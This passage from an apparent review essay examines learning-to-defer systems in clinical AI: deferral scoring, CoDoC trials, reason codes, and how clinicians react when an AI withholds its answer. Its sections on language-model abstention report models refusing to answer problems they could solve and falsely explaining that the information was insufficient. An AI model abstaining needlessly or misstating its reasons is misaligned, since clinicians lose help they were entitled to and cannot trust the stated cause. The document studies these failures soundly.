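Such a bonus changes who decides without changing anyone's accuracy. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time on some type of case and the clinician 95%. The system would answer without a bonus, but a bonus of 0.03 raises the score for deferring to 0.98, so the system defers and adds two errors per 100 such cases. The hidden pneumothorax in the table would also go to the radiologist if the bonus were more than 0.10.

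The same thing can happen under the antibiotic study's own scoring. In the deferral experiment, an effective first-line drug scored 1.00. An effective broad-spectrum drug scored 0.92, because heavy use of these drugs makes resistance more common. The researchers tried deferral bonuses of up to 0.10. With the largest bonus, deferring to a doctor who was certain to prescribe an effective broad-spectrum drug would score 1.02, so the system would defer even if it was certain that a first-line drug would work.

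Across the test set, doctors chose an ineffective drug 11.9% of the time. When the system deferred 45% of cases, it chose an ineffective drug for the remaining cases 2.0 percentage points less often than doctors did for those same cases. When it deferred 85%, the difference was 3.1 points. The system therefore kept the cases where it helped most, as the researchers intended.

But it also helped far fewer patients. By my calculation, it avoided about 11 ineffective prescriptions per 1,000 patients at the lower deferral rate and about 5 at the higher one. That may be worthwhile if doctors would otherwise ignore the advice, though the study did not test whether they would. Boominathan and colleagues describe the deferred cases as simple ones that physicians typically handle well, so a doctor who took "deferred" to mean "difficult" would often be wrong.

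### Clinical tests from 2022

Hospitals often cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system designed for this situation. CoDoC uses an existing program's confidence score to decide whether to use the program's answer or send the image through the normal clinical workflow.

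A system such as CoDoC learns from past cases that each include a diagnostic program's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed result. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the program or the clinicians do better, smoothing the estimates so that a few odd cases don't distort them. It then defers to the clinician in the range of scores where clinicians do better. A separate setting determines how much weight to give missed disease compared with false alarms.

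The table shows some of the results, with sensitivity first and specificity second. The two British rows come from different settings of CoDoC.

| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, set to find more cancers | 71.0% / 95.1% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| UK mammograms, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% / 96.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
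| US mammograms, a different program | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.2% / 67.7% | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% |

The British test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The clinicians' figures for this set come from the standard British workflow, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. In the setting that reduced false alarms, CoDoC cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

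The setting meant to find more cancers looks less impressive in absolute numbers, since it would have found about 14 more cancers but caused about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse than the clinicians' because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. The American sensitivity figures appear to be based on only about 30 cancers, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

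For tuberculosis, the researchers used X-rays and laboratory results from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka. CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial programs by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points while sending roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays to a radiologist. It did not improve the two strongest programs.

To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues gave the deferral rule up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the test data itself. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule produced very little gain for those two programs. Their confidence scores evidently did not identify the cases where radiologists would do better. A deferral rule that used the image as well as the score might still identify some of those cases.

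All of these workflows were simulated using recorded opinions, so CoDoC never actually deferred an image to a clinician to read. The simulations are good evidence that programs and clinicians make different mistakes, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a clinic.

In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks on the same diagnostic task. A smaller network then received the 50 outputs along with two measures of uncertainty and either gave a diagnosis or deferred.

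When diagnosing pleural effusion from chest X-rays, the system deferred 36% of patients and reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the rest. F1 combines the share of diseased patients detected with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. A learning-to-defer system without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69% of patients to reach the same score. For pneumothorax, the first system deferred 51% of patients and the second deferred 75% to reach an F1 score of 0.84.

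Despite the name, neither system learned anything about clinicians. Liu and colleagues used a constant penalty for deferral because few public datasets include diagnoses from several experts. Madras and colleagues proved that deferral with a constant penalty is a form of abstention. The lower deferral rate shows that the system was better at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones, but not that a clinician would do better on the 36% of cases it deferred. The study's overall F1 score is calculated as if clinicians diagnosed every deferred patient correctly. Liu and colleagues also removed images from the larger group to balance the data, so deferral rates could be quite different on a ward where few patients have an effusion.

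### Deferral in a hierarchy of findings

A chest X-ray report usually covers many findings, and some are types of others. For example, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is a type of lung opacity. In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied systems that mark each finding as present, absent or deferred. If a system decides each finding separately, it can report that consolidation is present but defer on whether there is any opacity, even though consolidation already means there is. It can also report no opacity and then ask the radiologist to check for consolidation.

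Strong and colleagues proved that this can happen even when every probability is exactly right. On two sets of chest X-rays with radiologists' annotations, separate decisions had incoherence rates of 10.7% and 5.0%. Outright contradictions, such as consolidation without opacity, almost never occurred, so ordinary methods for keeping labels consistent would miss most of the incoherence.

One solution is to consider only combinations of decisions that make sense together and choose the best one. This eliminated the incoherence, and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) stayed almost the same, at 0.853 compared with 0.852 on one dataset and 0.812 compared with 0.811 on the other. Strong and colleagues also trained a model with the hierarchy built in, which brought incoherence close to zero and raised balanced accuracy on the second dataset to 0.841.

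A system may also defer to keep its answers coherent. Suppose the model is right about consolidation with probability 0.96 and the radiologist with probability 0.95. For opacity, the probabilities are 0.97 for the model and 0.99 for the radiologist. If the system decided each finding separately, it would report consolidation and defer opacity, but the coherence rule forbids that combination. The total expected error is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 if the system reports both as present and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 if it defers both, so it defers both. It withholds its answer on consolidation to keep the handover consistent, even though that answer meets a 5% error standard and is more likely to be right than the radiologist's.

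### How well can a system know the clinician?

All of these methods except Liu and colleagues' rely on an estimate of the clinician's accuracy from past opinions. Those opinions usually come from clinicians who were reading every case. Once software handles the easy cases, a radiologist sees a higher share of difficult ones. The radiologist may read them better because there is more time for each, or worse because difficult cases are tiring. We can't determine which from CoDoC's simulations, because they reused opinions from the old workflow.

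Past opinions are also scarce. Mozannar and Sontag tested a remedy on everyday photographs, using annotators' labels for 5,000 images to predict where an annotator would go wrong on another 50,000. They then trained the system on the real and predicted errors together. Together, the system and annotator were 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% when the two parts were trained separately without the predicted errors. But this gain of about one point required much more human work, because the system left 48% of images to the annotator instead of 21%.

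A model that predicts who will make which mistakes can also go out of date. Doku trained classifiers to flag unusually large errors in predicted film ratings, and their AUC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to 0.61–0.62 when the data changed. The drop may be different for clinicians' errors, since these were a model's, but a hospital that changed its staff or scanners could face a similar problem.

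Clinicians also differ in accuracy. Two radiologists with an average accuracy of 90% might be right 97% and 83% of the time. If the model is right 88% of the time, a system that uses only the average will defer to both, and patients will do worse whenever the weaker radiologist is on duty. One remedy is to estimate each clinician's accuracy and send the case to the best available reader. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers extended learning to defer from one expert to several, and then to a population of experts.

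Madras and colleagues suggested training on decisions from many people instead, because people tend to make similar mistakes. CoDoC's results give this some support. It improved sensitivity by an average of 5.4 percentage points and specificity by an average of 0.9 points when used with readers whose opinions were not in its training data.

Combining a model with a person can also widen gaps in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with a classifier that flags offensive tweets. The gap in false-positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when a separately trained rule chose between them. A hospital therefore needs to check error rates by patient group for the whole system, including the deferred cases.

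Workload can change a clinician's accuracy within a day. Suppose a radiologist is right about clear fractures 98% of the time in the morning and 96% of the time at the end of a long shift. A system that is right 97% of the time, and always assumes the radiologist is right 98% of the time, will keep deferring fractures in the evening, when it would be more accurate than the radiologist. Sending every case to the best reader could make this worse by giving that reader the most work.

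Strong and colleagues cite methods that limit how many cases each expert receives. The system should then first defer the cases where the clinician helps most, so it would defer faint lines before fractures. Whether a particular fracture reaches the radiologist would depend partly on how many faint lines arrived that day.

Another remedy is to keep updating the estimates, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary while the system is in use. But updating requires prompt feedback on who was right. Follow-up in the British mammography data lasted 39 months, far too long for the system to detect that a radiologist is tired on a given day.

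## How is a reason attached to a deferral, and is it the true one?

A learning-to-defer system returns the same word, "deferred", for the faint line and the rib fracture, so a radiologist who wants the reason has to look elsewhere. Developers have tried at least four ways of supplying one: reporting the rule that caused the deferral, deriving a reason from the weights of the deferral model, having a language model write guidance for the clinician, and giving the system separate outputs for different needs.

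In all four cases, the stated reason was a cause of the deferral if the system would have answered with that reason removed and everything else unchanged. A reason that fails this test may still help the clinician, for instance by pointing to the right part of the scan, but it doesn't explain why the system deferred.

### A broken rule

VasQNet is a program that assesses from CT scans whether a surgeon could remove a pancreatic tumour. It uses outlines of the tumour and nearby blood vessels, which AI software draws. *Artificial intelligence for assessment of vascular involvement and tumor resectability on CT* shows one way to make such an assessment. The software measures how far around each vessel the tumour reaches, from 0 to 360 degrees, then applies Dutch guidelines to the largest value to class the tumour as resectable, borderline resectable or locally advanced. An error in the outlines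 can therefore change the class. If the tumour's outline overlaps a vessel that the tumour doesn't touch, for example, an operable tumour may look inoperable.

In *Improving the Reliability of Medical Diagnostic Models through Rule-Based Decision Deferral*, Bereska, Marquering and colleagues (2023) have VasQNet defer when the outlines break preset rules on vessel anatomy, tumour location or tumour size. Here the reason is the cause of the deferral, because the program answers if the outline is corrected so that it breaks no rule.

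The rules raised the program's agreement with a radiologist from 67% to 90% and withheld 31 answers, 17 of which would have been wrong. If the 90% covers only the scans that the program still answered, these figures fit a test set of about 60 scans. The rules would then have stopped 17 of about 20 wrong answers and 14 of about 40 right ones, leaving the program to answer about half the scans. An error rate of 55% on the withheld answers would fail any sensible acceptance standard, so as a group these deferrals reflect a capacity limit.

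A radiologist who knows the true cause of a deferral still doesn't know what went wrong with the scan. A size rule can reject an outline because the software included the wrong tissue or because the tumour is very large. The radiologist should redraw the outline in the first case and leave it alone in the second. A separate error rate for each rule would also show whether one rule caused most of the 14 lost correct answers.

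### Weights read off a deferral model

Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, built a system that decides when a text classifier should pass clinical text to GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose language model. No clinician receives the deferred cases. The classifiers are medical versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. In one task, the system looks for sentences that describe an adverse drug event. In the other, it judges from hospital discharge summaries whether a treatment was effective, harmful or neutral.

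The deferral model is a logistic regression with 18 features. It measures each feature in standard deviations from the average, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that BERT is wrong. If that probability is above a threshold, the text goes to GPT-5-nano. When a feature has a positive weight, higher values make deferral more likely.

| Feature | Adverse drug events | Treatment outcomes |
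|---|---|---|
| Entropy of BERT's probabilities | +0.82 | +0.91 |
| Gap between the top two classes | −0.71 | −0.68 |
| Highest class probability | −0.54 | −0.47 |
| Length of the text | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| Causal wording, such as "caused by" | −0.38 | – |
| The word "discontinued" | – | −0.44 |

If a sentence in the adverse-event task has entropy two standard deviations above average, and a gap and highest probability each two below, entropy adds 1.64 to the log-odds of deferral, the gap adds 1.42 and the highest probability adds 1.08. A display built from these weights would list three reasons, but they would all be the same reason, because with only two classes all three numbers come from a single probability.

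The published weights also seem inconsistent with the fitting method. With two classes, the gap between the probabilities is always twice the highest probability minus one, so the two features are identical once standardised. The method Kondadadi and Ortega describe penalises large weights and should have given identical features equal weights, but they report −0.71 and −0.54. They also give BioBERT's error rate on this task as 12% in one place and its accuracy as 94.8% in another. The broad finding that uncertainty dominates is plausible, but the exact weights need checking.

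The weights give the cause of a deferral in a narrow sense, because the weighted sum is what sends a text to GPT-5-nano. But they only summarise which features accompanied BERT's errors in past data, which doesn't explain why an answer is unreliable. BERT was more likely to be wrong on longer texts, perhaps because they mention several drugs. Cutting words from a discharge summary would lower the score and might stop the deferral, but BERT's answer could be just as wrong as before. Kondadadi and Ortega acknowledge that some of the patterns may be spurious and that clinicians would need to check them.

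Kondadadi and Ortega trained their deferral model only on whether BERT was wrong, and used the combined results only to choose the threshold. Its weights therefore can't support the reason "the other model is better at this". Like Liu and colleagues' system, it abstains and then hands the case over. This can still work well when the other model is weaker overall. On adverse drug events, GPT-5-nano alone had an F1 score of 0.765 and BioBERT had 0.911, but passing 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano raised the combined score to 0.928.

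### Guidance written by a language model

A reason such as a weight of +0.82 on entropy is not much help to a doctor with a patient waiting. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) object that with ordinary deferral, the expert may rely too heavily on the system's answer when it gives one and has to work unassisted when it defers. They propose a system that only writes guidance and leaves every decision to the expert, and they report preliminary results on a medical diagnosis task.

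In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2025), Strong, Men and Noble use a language model to classify the disorders in medical reports. The model passes uncertain predictions to a person and adds written guidance. Their system uses open models that can run on modest computers. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, objects to proprietary models because of privacy concerns and because users cannot see their internal state. The second objection matters here because anyone who cannot see a model's probabilities has only its text for judging whether a stated reason is the true one.

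In this design, uncertainty causes the deferral, and the system would still defer if the accompanying guidance were deleted. The guidance might draw attention to the phrase "possible consolidation" in a report, which a doctor may well find useful. But the model's uncertainty might have come from unfamiliar abbreviations used by the hospital that wrote the report, and nothing in the design makes the guidance mention them. A tester could check whether the phrase contributed to the uncertainty by deleting it and seeing whether the model's confidence rises.

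Strong and colleagues present their pilot study as evidence that the system works in practice. A pilot can show that guidance helps the reader, but it would take something like the deletion test to show that the guidance identifies the cause of the deferral.

Even a reason as simple as "the model was uncertain" depends on good calibration. Strong and colleagues point out that the usual measures of calibration have drawbacks when some outcomes are much rarer than others, as in most healthcare data, and they propose an adjusted measure. Suppose a model reads 1,000 reports. On the 950 without a disorder, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. On the 50 with the disorder, it is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 1.5 percentage points overall but 30 points for patients with the disorder, and the model's output would rarely indicate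 uncertainty about them.

### Asking for information or handing over

A doctor who learns that a blood result is missing can get it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) therefore gave language models three actions instead of a choice between answering and abstaining. DECIDE gives a diagnosis. ASK requests one more piece of information about the patient, after which the model must choose DECIDE or DEFER. DEFER transfers the case to a clinician.

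One experiment used 50 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis, and showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's record, for 200 test cases. The models could not see how much of the record was still hidden. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. In the most common disagreement, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for information while Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra both gave a diagnosis, so a clinician would have seen "information missing" from one product and a diagnosis from the other two for the same record.

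ASK is the model's own label for why it has not answered. The model gives this label with the decision rather than afterwards, but no separate component confirms it. The label amounts to a prediction that more information would help, which can be tested.

Qwen did badly on the simplest test, choosing ASK for 25 of the 50 patients even with the complete record, when the dataset contained no further information. Gemini did so for three patients and GPT for one. Qwen's answers are somewhat defensible, because it had no way to detect that the record was complete, and a doctor with a real patient can nearly always find out more. But if a clinician were shown ASK as the reason for a deferral, it would prompt a search for information without indicating what was missing.

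Yang and Wu also compared the item that Qwen chose with an item picked at random from the same hidden record, in 105 cases.

| After one more item | Chosen by Qwen | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave the right diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Right, among the diagnoses given | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The chosen items seem to have made Qwen answer more often, although even that result is of borderline statistical significance. They did not clearly make it right more often. In the 81 cases where the two items differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, with outcomes ranked from best to worst as right diagnosis, handover and wrong diagnosis. So a request for a particular item may indicate what would lead the model to answer, without indicating what information the diagnosis requires. The DEFER label is even less informative,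 because ambiguous evidence, an unfamiliar disease and a provider's rule could all produce it.

The study is small, uses synthetic patients, and has no agreed right action for each case. Yang and Wu ran GPT with its reasoning switched off but left the other two models on default settings, so some of the disagreement may come from the settings.

Another comparison suggests that whether a model withholds an answer can depend partly on what other options it has, a cause that none of these labels covers. When Qwen could only decide or abstain, it gave 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When the only change was to allow the three actions, 43 of the 105 cases no longer ended in a right diagnosis, while 14 of the 32 wrong ones ended in a right diagnosis or a handover.

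### When the option itself prompts abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, studied this effect directly and then asked the models why they had abstained. They mainly used 1,000 logic problems, half from a synthetic set called FLD and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion, and every conclusion in this sample is definitely true or false. Three models answered first with only "True" and "False" as options, then with "Unknown" added.

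Adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. The table also includes the study's only medical data, 500 four-option questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions.

| Share of answers that were "Unknown" | FLD (logic) | FOLIO (logic) | MedQA (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% | 19.4% | 0.6% |
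| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4% | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 15.4% | 1.0% |

Ling and colleagues then went back to the logic problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown", removed that option and required an answer. The models were right on 66.1% of them, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either knows the answer or tosses a coin, and knows it for a share α of the problems, the share of right answers is

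α + (1 − α)/2,

which makes α about 32%. Roughly a third of the abstentions would then have hidden an answer that the model could work out. The figure varied a great deal. On FLD, GPT-5.4-nano was right only 52.5% of the time when it had to answer, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

In a separate run, the models had to say whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult or because the information given was insufficient for anyone to answer it. They chose insufficient information for 94.6% to 100% of the abstentions, depending on the model and the problem set. That explanation was false every time, because all the problems had answers. "Too difficult" would have been a fair explanation for perhaps two-thirds of the abstentions, but the models almost never chose it. Neither explanation was true for the remaining third.

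The reasoning that a model wrote out before abstaining would not have helped a hospital much here. Ling and colleagues used another model to extract a conclusion from the reasoning behind each abstention. When the reasoning favored one answer, that answer was correct only 52% of the time.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The prompt that required an answer also told the model that the problem was solvable and that it should take more care, which may have produced better work than the first attempt. The list of explanations had only two entries, and neither was that the prompt had offered a way out. According to a note in the paper, the models ran on a partner company's own servers and behaved very differently from the public versions. The "Unknown" answers did carry some information, since the models chose that option for 85.1% of a separate set of problems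 that really were undetermined.

The paper's evidence for the effect is more convincing than its explanation. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular", the models still chose it nearly as often, so they concluded that the mere presence of an extra option causes the abstention. But the prompts still asked whether each conclusion was true, false or undetermined. Given the options "True", "False" and "Triangular", a model could easily infer that "Triangular" meant "undetermined". A prompt without the word "undetermined" would have been a better test.

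The same detail may help to explain the medical results. The MedQA prompt added "Unknown" as a fifth option but never mentioned that a question might have no answer, and it produced about 20 abstentions in 1,500 attempts. The 66% figure and the false explanations come only from the logic problems, so the same percentages may not hold for clinical questions. However, many clinical uses are more like the logic task than an exam. A system that checks whether a note describes a drug reaction chooses between yes and no, and a careful developer may well add "cannot be determined".

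Smaller models may be more at risk of abstaining on answerable problems. In the Gemma family, training to follow instructions increased such abstention in the two smaller versions and made little difference in the two larger ones. Hospitals that choose small models to keep patient data on their own computers would have particular reason to test for this problem.

### What language models give as their reason for refusing

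*You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorts refusals into four kinds by the reason they give. A bare refusal gives no reason. A capacity-based refusal cites something the model lacks, such as information, a tool or a body. A policy-based one cites the provider's rules or the model's guidelines, and an ethics-based one cites harm, illegality or the wrongness of the request. The study tested 12 models on 200 harmful prompts, running four of the models in a reasoning mode as well. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels for the stated reason matched human labels in 72 of 77 test cases.

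Of the 2,461 responses that did not carry out the request, 70.2% gave an ethical reason, 23.0% gave none, 6.0% cited policy and 0.8% cited capacity. All 16 configurations received the same prompts, but their explanations differed widely. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical one in 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy in 21%.

These categories describe how a refusal is worded, which could be quite different from what caused it. Safety training probably causes most of these refusals, whether they mention harm, mention guidelines or give no reason. Qwen3-32B refused about as often in its standard mode (126 prompts) as in its reasoning mode (123), but the share of refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9% in reasoning mode, and the share with an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. The other three pairs showed no such consistent shift.

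In 58 cases, the provider's system blocked the response before any text from the model appeared, and the error message pointed to a safety filter. The study did not classify these cases because there was no wording to classify. They still provide the clearest evidence of a cause and would be the easiest to audit, since the trigger is on record.

The low figure for capacity is weak evidence about clinical use, because the study chose prompts that models should refuse. Only ten of the 200 prompts were in the specialised advice category, which is the closest to a doctor's question and had the lowest refusal rate, 47%. We can't tell from the results how often a model that could read an X-ray report would claim to lack the information.

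### Reason codes that a clinician could use

A language model's own explanation is therefore a poor source for a reason code. The software should assign the code from a log of what stopped the answer, and keep any written guidance in a separate field. The proposed set of codes below draws on the systems in this section and the scores and deferral rules described earlier. Nobody has yet tested it with clinicians.

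| Reason code | What the log must show | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | The named rule that the image or outline broke | Inspect the image or outline, then correct or repeat it |
| Missing information | The named item, and that the record lacks it | Supply the item and run the system again |
| Evenly balanced evidence | The leading answers, their probabilities and the threshold | Read the case, or order a test that separates those answers |
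| Unfamiliar case | The score for unfamiliarity and its limit | Read the case without relying on the system's probabilities |
| Clinician likely to do better | The estimated accuracy of both the model and the clinician | Read the case as usual, without assuming that it is difficult |
| Rule about the request | The rule and the person responsible for it | Use another source, or ask that person to review the rule |
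| Cause unknown | No identifiable trigger | Read the case, draw no conclusion about its difficulty, and report the gap |

The code for missing information needs the strictest condition because Qwen often output a request for more information when the record was complete. If the system cannot identify an item that is absent from the record, the code should be "cause unknown". The code for balanced evidence should always include the threshold, because a hospital may have set it more strictly than its acceptance standard requires. Forced answers on a group of similar cases can later show whether the threshold was stricter than necessary.

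Some cases will need two codes. If a ten-year-old's X-ray is also blurred, a system that records only the first trigger might report the failed image check. The radiographer would repeat the X-ray, exposing the child to more radiation, and the age rule would still block the answer.

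## What do clinicians do when the system withholds its answer?

Simulations of deferral, such as those for CoDoC, assume that a clinician reads a withheld case exactly as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. When the software withheld its answer, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was roughly the same as without the software, but they seemed to miss more of the conditions their patients had.

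### The respiratory failure experiment

The clinicians read cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a common emergency that doctors often misdiagnose. Each case included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians rated the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing. They then chose among antibiotics, intravenous diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the true diagnosis.

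Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score for each of the three conditions. The other 134 saw the same scores, except where the model was likely to mislead them. In place of those scores, the screen displayed "the model defers to you" and gave no reason. A clinician in this group might see scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia.

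The model made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The table covers the 28 that it mostly got wrong, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67) | 62% (47–74) |
| Condition present but missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65) | 21% (10–39) |
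| Treatment correct | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its abstract gives diagnostic accuracy as 66%, 56% and 64%, which is the same pattern.

Wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate. Withholding those predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its original level, but treatment accuracy recovered less than half of what it had lost. Nearly all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed as many conditions and treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions. This is surprising because, when a patient has a condition, a wrong prediction rates that condition as unlikely. Withholding a prediction about pneumonia was apparently no safer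 for a patient with pneumonia than telling the clinician it was unlikely.

For every 100 conditions present, clinicians who saw the message missed 7 more diagnoses and 11 more treatments than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues report these as increases of 18% and 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, so the evidence for an increase in missed diagnoses is weaker.

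The cases without AI always came first, so some of the extra misses could have come from tiredness or haste later in the survey. Random assignment guards against this only in the comparison between the two AI groups, which had almost the same miss rates. A third group working without AI throughout would have shown how much the order mattered.

### Choosing what to withhold by looking at the diagnosis

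Jabbour and colleagues picked the 28 by hand, comparing the model's predictions with the true diagnoses, rather than building a system that decides when to withhold. This let them study how clinicians react without also testing how well a machine chooses, which is sensible for a first experiment. A deployed system could not choose this way because it would not know the true diagnosis.

The forced answers on those 28 predictions were right only 10% of the time, which is an extreme capacity limit and much worse than guessing. If a confidence score could identify yes-or-no predictions that were wrong nine times in ten, the developer could simply reverse them. A real threshold would withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones, and clinicians would lose the benefit of those right answers.

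The study's other figures allow a rough estimate of when withholding is worthwhile. Seeing the remaining 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time, raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%. Seeing the 28 bad predictions rather than the deferral message lowered accuracy from 62% to 53%; only 10% of those predictions were right. If the effect on accuracy changes linearly with the share of predictions that are right, withholding helps only when fewer than about 59% of the withheld answers would have been right.

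An acceptance standard of 5% error is far stricter than that. It would withhold a group of answers that were right 90% of the time, and roughly six correct diagnoses per 100 would be lost. Policy-driven withholding, which blocks answers that are right at least 95% of the time, would lose slightly more. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, since the line is drawn through two points with wide intervals and counts a missed pneumonia as no worse than a false alarm. But the gap between 59% and 95% is large enough that a hospital should check whether its standard is helping its doctors.

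Withheld cases were also harder for people. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed 63% of the 28 conditions correctly, compared with 80% of the others.

### Why might clinicians miss more?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. The simplest is that clinicians take a withheld answer to mean that the condition is absent. This would have been a bad inference in the experiment. Judging by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, about half of the withheld conditions were present, compared with about a third of all 135.

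The researchers had tried to prevent this misreading. Before seeing any deferrals, clinicians had to choose the correct meaning of a deferral from three options, and they could not continue until they did. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The clinicians had therefore seen the rule, but they could have found the answer by elimination, or understood it and still found a blank space reassuring.

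If clinicians took a withheld answer to mean "no", they would diagnose the condition less often, both in patients who have it and in patients who don't. The diagnoses fit this, since missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% and false alarms fell from 28% to 21%. Missed treatments also rose, by 11 points, but unneeded treatments didn't fall as this explanation predicts. They stayed at about 40%, which looks more like worse judgement than greater reluctance to treat. The uncertainty intervals are wide, so either pattern could be partly due to chance.

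A second possibility is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure may settle on heart failure and forget about pneumonia. If so, clinicians should miss the withheld condition more often when the displayed scores are high than when they are low, whereas clinicians who read a withheld score as "no" should miss it in both situations. Jabbour and colleagues could test this with their existing data, but they do not report the comparison. Their data can show little about patients with more than one withheld score, because the 28 predictions came from 23 patients.

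The third explanation is that a deferral makes the case seem harder, which pushes clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking. Jabbour and colleagues cite research linking such thinking to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder with deferrals, at 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 with every prediction shown. A difference of at most a tenth of a point seems small to explain 11 extra missed treatments per 100. The median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes with deferrals and 19 without, which gives no clear sign of slower thinking, though timing each case separately would be a better test.

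Less experienced staff may react differently. Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy from 68% to 45% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, but only from 64% to 58% among physicians. Withholding the predictions raised accuracy to 59% and 62%, respectively. The study was too small to test these differences.

### Showing the prediction along with the deferral

A system that defers can still show the clinician what it would have answered. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on 198 members of the public, who judged whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with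 both.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time with the deferral notice alone. The paper's averages imply about 59% with both messages and between 56% and 57% with the prediction alone, so the notice raised accuracy and showing the prediction lowered it.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall because people had more difficulty with the photographs the model got wrong. When the model was right, most people had already reached the same answer, so its prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing, and its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. Bondi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time. If these gains and losses stayed the same, the model would have had to be right 63% of the time for its predictions to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

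Bondi and colleagues suspect the notice helped because people concentrated more when they knew a photograph was difficult, but they did not record how long anyone took. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict the clinical one. They report overall accuracy, which could hide a shift from false alarms to misses, and their participants answered one question per photograph, so they had no neighbouring scores to distract them. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other data or levels of expertise.

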